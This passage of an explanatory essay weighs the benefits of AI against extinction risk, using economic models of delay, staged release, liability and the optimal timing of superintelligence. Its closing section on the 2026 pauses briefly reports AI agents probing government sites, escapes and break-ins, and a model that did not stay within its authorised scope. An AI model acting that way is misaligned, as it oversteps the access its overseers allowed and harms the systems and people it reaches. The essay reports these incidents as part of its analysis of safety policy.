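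Inventors also bear little of the harm they cause. The companies that sold leaded petrol did not pay for the damage to children's brains, and that damage doesn't appear in business productivity statistics. When both benefits and harms fall mostly on other people, a market may produce too few safe inventions and too many dangerous ones. Nordhaus's estimate supports spending more on vaccines, but it is much weaker evidence that companies have too little reason to build a risky technology.

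### What AI has achieved so far

AI's best-established scientific success is predicting the shapes of proteins, which largely determine what they do in the body. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Independent laboratories have checked many of the predictions and use them routinely, though some parts of the predicted shapes are much less reliable than others.

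Medicines take longer, because even a perfect candidate needs trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% of these drugs passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which looks for signs that a drug works, about 40% passed, which is roughly the usual rate. The samples were small, but the results suggest that AI may be better at designing safe molecules than at finding out how to treat a disease.

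In a more recent and encouraging trial, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested rentosertib, a drug that AI helped to design, on 71 people with a fatal disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial could easily give a different result.

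In mathematics, AI can produce results without waiting for experiments on cells or patients. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement in each Lean proof matches the paper's claim, and someone has to decide which of the 722 results matter.

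Credit is harder to assign when AI works with people. In September 2026 Anthropic said its AI system, Claude, had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). The discovery could be real and useful whoever deserves the credit. But if the researchers had already done most of the work, the discovery is weaker evidence for Amodei's prediction that AI will make such discoveries ten times as often.

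More work doesn't always produce more that people can use. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release as before.

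The extra code may have improved existing programs or may lead to new ones later, but it may also have waited for someone to test it and decide whether anyone wanted it. Programmers in METR's trial felt faster while AI was slowing them down, which is another reason to measure finished work. Both findings fit the history of electrification, in which a faster motor achieved little until the rest of the factory changed.

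### One per cent or an explosion?

Economists' forecasts of growth from AI differ enormously. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, made one of the smallest estimates. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average saving on that work:

- AI could help with about 20% of tasks, measured by their share of the economy.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
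- AI would reduce the total cost of doing these tasks by about 14.4%.

Since 4.6% of 14.4% is 0.66%, productivity would be at most about 0.66% higher after ten years. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with inputs they considered more realistic. Their central estimate was 0.68 percentage points of extra growth every year, about ten times as much.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider whether the world economy could grow by around 30% a year, about ten times its current rate. They find this plausible if AI can replace people in nearly all work, but they think high confidence would be unjustified.

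| Forecast | Change after ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | Productivity at most about 0.7% higher |
| Aghion and Bunel | Productivity about 7% higher |
| Growth of 30% a year | Economy about 14 times as large |

AI's effect on growth depends mainly on whether it remains a tool for some tasks or can take over nearly all of them. Today a company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output, because each worker can use only so many machines. If AI could do the workers' jobs, investors could buy more labour as well as machinery. Doubling both would roughly double output, and people could invest part of the extra output in more of both. If AI also did research, better technology would speed up growth further.

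A few tasks that only people can do would limit this growth. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI can do 90 of them instantly but the other ten still need a person. The same workforce can then make at most ten times as many products, however clever the AI becomes. If half the hours need a person, output can at most double. Amodei's air force has the same problem when it runs out of planes. The limit is less strict if customers will accept a substitute that AI can make by itself.

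These forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of AI. Acemoglu looked ten years ahead and based his 20% on what researchers in 2023 thought language models could do, and his 23% on a study of AI that interprets images. AI has improved a great deal since then, so his inputs are probably too low. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would follow from AI that could replace workers in general, and their result isn't evidence that such AI will arrive soon.

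Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries shows how demanding explosive growth would be. In it, their economies grow by 20% a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's current income per person within 5 to 10 years. Starting from about $2,000 a person, 20% growth would give roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, close to China's present level of about $13,000. But the region's population is growing by about 2.5% a year, which would reduce the ten-year figure to about $9,700. Amodei says he is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to solve with intelligence than diseases are.

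### What a good record can't prove

Even if technology has brought large net gains for 200 years, the next technology may be able to end humanity. Suppose 100 important inventions have come and gone without doing so. If each had the same independent chance p of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all of them was (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%. The record is therefore strong evidence only against risks above about 3% per invention, and a 3% chance of extinction would be alarming.

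The evidence is weaker than this, because inventions such as bicycles and refrigerators could never have killed everybody. If only three of the 100 inventions could have, the same calculation rules out only risks above 63%. Only survivors can compile such a list, and even if Thomas is right that they can count their survival as evidence of safety, three cases provide very little evidence.

Societies have seen thousands of technologies cause accidents, pollution and unemployment, and have usually recovered. This record is a reason to expect recovery from similar harm, but it would be a mistake to be as confident about a technology whose worst effect is permanent.

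This objection is a problem for Andreessen, who relies partly on the failure of earlier alarms. It matters less to Deutsch, who doesn't think past trends can predict the future. He bases his confidence on an explanation of how people solve problems, but people can only solve problems this way if they survive their mistakes long enough to correct them.

### The danger of standing still

The optimists' best reply is that a society without new technology isn't safe either. Deutsch points out that nobody can take precautions against a danger that nobody has foreseen. General knowledge and wealth let people respond quickly when such a danger appears. When COVID-19 appeared, scientists could design vaccines within weeks because others had spent decades studying messenger RNA for different reasons. Amodei notes that the first of these vaccines took nine months to approve, much less than usual.

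Rejecting a technology can also cause deaths that nobody notices. Amodei lists nuclear power among the advances that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by 2009, mainly by replacing coal. If that is roughly right, choosing coal over nuclear power for fear of accidents caused additional deaths. But those deaths occurred year after year, and countries could still reverse the decision during that time.

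The philosopher William MacAskill (2022) similarly argues in *What We Owe the Future* that if progress stopped now, people would keep nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer diseases, but might never develop good defences against them. Ord roughly estimates the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 a century. If that risk stayed the same for 1,000 centuries, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 63%. Natural dangers, which Ord puts at about 1 in 10,000 a century, would add up to about 10% over the same period.

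These figures are a strong argument against giving up technological progress for good, but a much weaker one against delaying a single dangerous technology. At Ord's rates, a ten-year delay would bring only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from nuclear war and 1 in 100,000 from nature. The argument also supports some inventions more than others, because better vaccines and asteroid telescopes reduce existing dangers, while a new weapon adds to them. Optimists often reply that nobody can tell in advance which inventions will prove protective, and the history of messenger RNA gives them some support. But even without foreseeing COVID-19, people could tell that vaccine research was more likely to protect people than nerve gas research.

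## Does the chance of misjudgment justify delay?

A society that wants to keep inventing can still hold back one technology until it knows more about it. Even if the society's estimates of its effects are right on average, it may do better to wait when it can't undo a mistake.

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 10% chance of doing damage worth 500. Adopting it now gives an average of 90 − 50 = 40, which looks worthwhile. If waiting a few years would reveal whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, and would reduce the benefits by only 10, the society could adopt it only if it was beneficial, for an average of 0.9 × 90 = 81. Waiting is the better choice in this example, but small changes to the example would make it better to adopt the technology now.

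| Situation | Adopt now | Wait first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage is permanent, and waiting costs 10 | 40 | 81 |
| Society can withdraw the technology after damage of only 20 | 88 | 81 |
| Damage is permanent, but waiting costs 60 | 40 | 36 |
| Damage is permanent, and waiting costs 10 but reveals nothing | 40 | 31 |

Waiting makes sense if the mistake would be permanent, people would learn something by waiting, and the delay would do little harm. People who disagree about delaying AI mostly disagree about the last two conditions. If AI would cure diseases, the harm from delay includes every death from those diseases in the meantime.

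### The urn of inventions

Bostrom argues for much stronger controls on technology in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones bring both benefit and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, although European ships and weapons had much the same effect on some peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them.

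Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. An atomic bomb needs rare materials and a large industry, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would have used it, as in Sotos's model of biotechnology, and governments could not have made everybody forget how to make it.

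Slower invention would not remove the danger of inventing a catastrophic technology. If one invention in 1,000 is catastrophic and a civilisation makes ten inventions a year, it will make a catastrophic one after 100 years on average. Making five a year extends that to 200 years, but the civilisation still makes a catastrophic one eventually. Delay helps only if people use the time to learn which technologies to avoid or to protect themselves.

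Bostrom's remedies are stronger global governance and more preventive policing. He writes that the world would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to cope with a discovery that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people, and that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone made the discovery. Readers disagree about whether he recommends this. In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the essayist insisted that Bostrom advocates such surveillance for a world where a discovery of this kind is possible, and said it would not help even there.

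Surveillance on this scale would itself be a transformative technology, and a society could misjudge its effects too. Suppose surveillance would halve a 2% chance of drawing such a ball this century, a reduction of one percentage point. If there is more than a 1% chance that the people running it would establish a permanent tyranny, which Greaves counts as about as bad as extinction, surveillance would do more harm than good. Nobody knows either probability, and a government would have to act before the danger was visible. Surveillance of individuals also would not restrain the governments conducting it.

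### Adopting slowly in order to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a less drastic form of caution. In its model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous use, and if it does, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back.

When the two technologies suit a sector equally well, apart from their quality, it should switch if

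N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g₁)]

The left side is this year's gain, where N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the total value a trapped sector would lose, where d is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g gives the present value of an endless stream that grows at g a year, when people discount the future at ρ a year.

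Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls and more sectors can safely switch. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have switched would be trapped. Damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. With these figures, the rule gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched.

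| Year | Chance that a disaster is coming | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the faster a technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it after the first couple of decades. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement increases the potential damage. It also makes the distant future more valuable, and a short delay loses little of that value. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

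The example exaggerates how long people should wait, because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so it offers little gain in the early years. If it started 50% better, about 58% of sectors should have switched by year 20 in the slower-improving case, compared with 3% in the table.

A more serious problem is that, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so people learn as much by waiting as by using it. That may be true of some misuse, which experts can spot early. But if harm appears only when the technology is used, a country that holds back learns nothing, as in the last row of the opening example. They acknowledge this, and suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors could then be better than keeping it out of all sectors.

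### How much risk is growth worth?

Trapped sectors lose output in that model, but humanity survives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs growth against extinction. Each year of using AI raises consumption by a rate g and brings a probability δ that everyone dies. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% risk of extinction, another year costs 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption and brings 10%, so society should continue. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and it should never start.

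Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so if the risk is 1% a year, they should stop using AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by γ. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra pound halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. With γ at 1, society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of about 4%.

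Jones also considers a one-time gamble in which people adopt AI and either die immediately or enjoy its benefits from then on. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same, and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

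When γ is above 1, the benefit anyone can get from consumption is limited, so infinite wealth is hardly better than very fast growth. Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way, so longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than any amount of wealth does.

Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and his table does not show what risk AI developers may take. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is much worse. He also compares adopting AI now only with never adopting it. A 25% risk is acceptable in his model when γ is 2 and AI doubles lifespans, but if ten years of safety research would reduce that risk to 5%, society would do much better to wait and then adopt AI. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to allow pauses. In August 2025 he reported a programming error in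 his results, and with the corrected code, a pause was the best choice in some cases where it had not been before.

### Hurrying through the dangerous years

In Jones's models, a society that gives up AI faces no risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops that assumption, since nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already exist. The chance of surviving forever is e^−X, where X is the sum of the risks in every future year. If the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, faster progress lowers X because people spend less time at each dangerous level.

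Suppose humanity is in a stage that carries a risk of 0.5% a year and would last 100 years at today's pace. X is then 0.5, and the chance of getting through is 61%. At twice the pace, the stage lasts 50 years, so X falls to 0.25 and the chance rises to 78%. Growth can also help because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

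In an earlier version, Aschenbrenner called the period of high risk a "time of perils". He warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if economic growth greatly increases the danger and the returns from safety research soon diminish. Commenters on the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* added that a rich country may still build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered. Greater wealth also doesn't solve the problem of the racing teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

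Some risks come from the advance itself, such as an experiment that goes wrong. According to a passage of the paper reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the total risk stays the same if acceleration merely brings such experiments forward, but rises if rushing makes them more dangerous.

To see how these effects compete, let s be the speed of progress, with 1 as today's. Let b be the yearly risk from existing technology and as² the yearly risk from new experiments, so that doubling the speed quadruples the second risk. A stage that takes 100 years at today's speed takes 100/s years, and the total risk is

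X = (100/s) × (b + as²) = 100 × (b/s + as)

This is smallest when s = √(b/a). If b is 0.5% and a is 0.1%, the safest speed is about 2.2 times today's. If a is 2% instead, it is half of today's. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and possibly high. But the safest speed depends on the relative sizes of risks that nobody has measured.

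Their main result also concerns faster progress in every field at once, so it is no objection to a pause in AI alone.

### The deaths that delay would cause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues against long delays by considering only the effects on people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient.

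Without superintelligence, people have about 40 more years to live on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%.

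If they can also launch later, they should balance the risk that waiting removes against the deaths it allows. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk from AI. Waiting is worthwhile until that risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the chance of extinction is about 19%. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

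| Chance of extinction if launched now | Research removes 1% of it a year | Research removes 10% a year | Research removes 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

The best delay can be shorter when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or when it is very fast, because its benefits arrive soon.

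Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it fully, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also points out that somebody who is old or seriously ill has more reason to want an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old does.

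The results depend heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the 97% limit would fall to 33%. The best delay would grow from eight months to almost 11 years, assuming a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. Cures for ageing that did not need superintelligence would also make it safer to wait, as Bostrom acknowledges.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out everyone not yet born, which is its largest omission. If they are counted and humanity could otherwise last ten million years, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk of extinction by only slightly more than one in ten million. Bostrom left this view for later work, though he had made a similar point in 2003. When the paper was discussed on LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would cite its calculation as support for speeding up, even though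 it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was not defending the view behind the calculation as correct, but that it might be one part of a more plausible position.

Bostrom's use of averages is also open to objection. He notes that x can stand for the expected share of people killed. The simple model therefore treats a launch certain to kill 97% of people as roughly an even trade, because the remaining 3% would live for so long. His later models reduce this problem by giving less weight to each extra year of a very long life. Another objection is that a patient chooses her own surgery, whereas a few companies or governments would be choosing for everybody. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, classes the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent"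 in present circumstances.

Bostrom's warnings about badly designed pauses don't depend on his arithmetic. A pause with an exemption for national security could move AI research into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended, leaving people no time to get used to weaker systems. A pause might also become permanent. He is least worried about a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. It would also be short, since he puts current leads at a few months.

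### Narrower kinds of delay

Governments can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom has long argued for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Suppose an AI system can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and engineers can repair 20 a day. If the engineers get the system first, delaying its release to everyone else by 50 days would give them time to repair all the flaws. This approach works only if people can tell which technologies are protective and can keep the tool from leaking during the delay. It is less useful where the defence takes decades.

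Staged release is another option. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a regulator decides whether an AI system can go straight to the public or must begin with a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. The economists prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes.

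Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar rule for whole sectors. Companies could use AI freely where it can do little damage, but could not use it for the most dangerous purposes until a set date. A single tax on AI use would not achieve this if the most harmful uses did little harm to the companies themselves, because those companies would still adopt AI first. A short trial would still miss harm that takes as long to appear as that of leaded petrol.

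Making companies liable for the harm they cause would give them a reason to delay a product until it is safe, while leaving the decision to them. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth £100 billion has a 1% chance of causing £10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is £100 billion, but the company can expect to pay only £1 billion. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large accidents. Neither liability nor insurance would help with extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

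### The pauses of 2026

AI companies delayed some of their work in 2026, mostly after that summer's escapes and break-ins. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to outside tests of its systems' hacking ability and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training.

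OpenAI went further in September. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), it paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

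On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators can find dangers, but they don't slow anything unless somebody acts on their findings. The AI Futures Project had published tentative proposals for regulation in August, in *How to Pace the US Frontier*.

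Others opposed slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. That day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

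The pauses are some evidence that the companies corrected a misjudgment, because shelving a finished product is expensive. OpenAI seems to have concluded that its safeguards were weaker than it had thought. But a US senator was investigating it, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it along with other AI companies, so it may also have wanted to look careful. The companies revised only their view of their own safeguards, after those safeguards had failed. None of the pauses tested whether anybody had correctly estimated what more powerful AI would do.

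Most of these measures were also voluntary, so the companies could decide when to end them. New York has passed a law covering developers of the most advanced AI, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). But in July the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 or later, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

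Companies can drop their promises to delay. In February Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It has since moved towards selling shares to the public. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Shareholders may be less willing than Anthropic's founders to let it hold back a finished model while a rival sells one.
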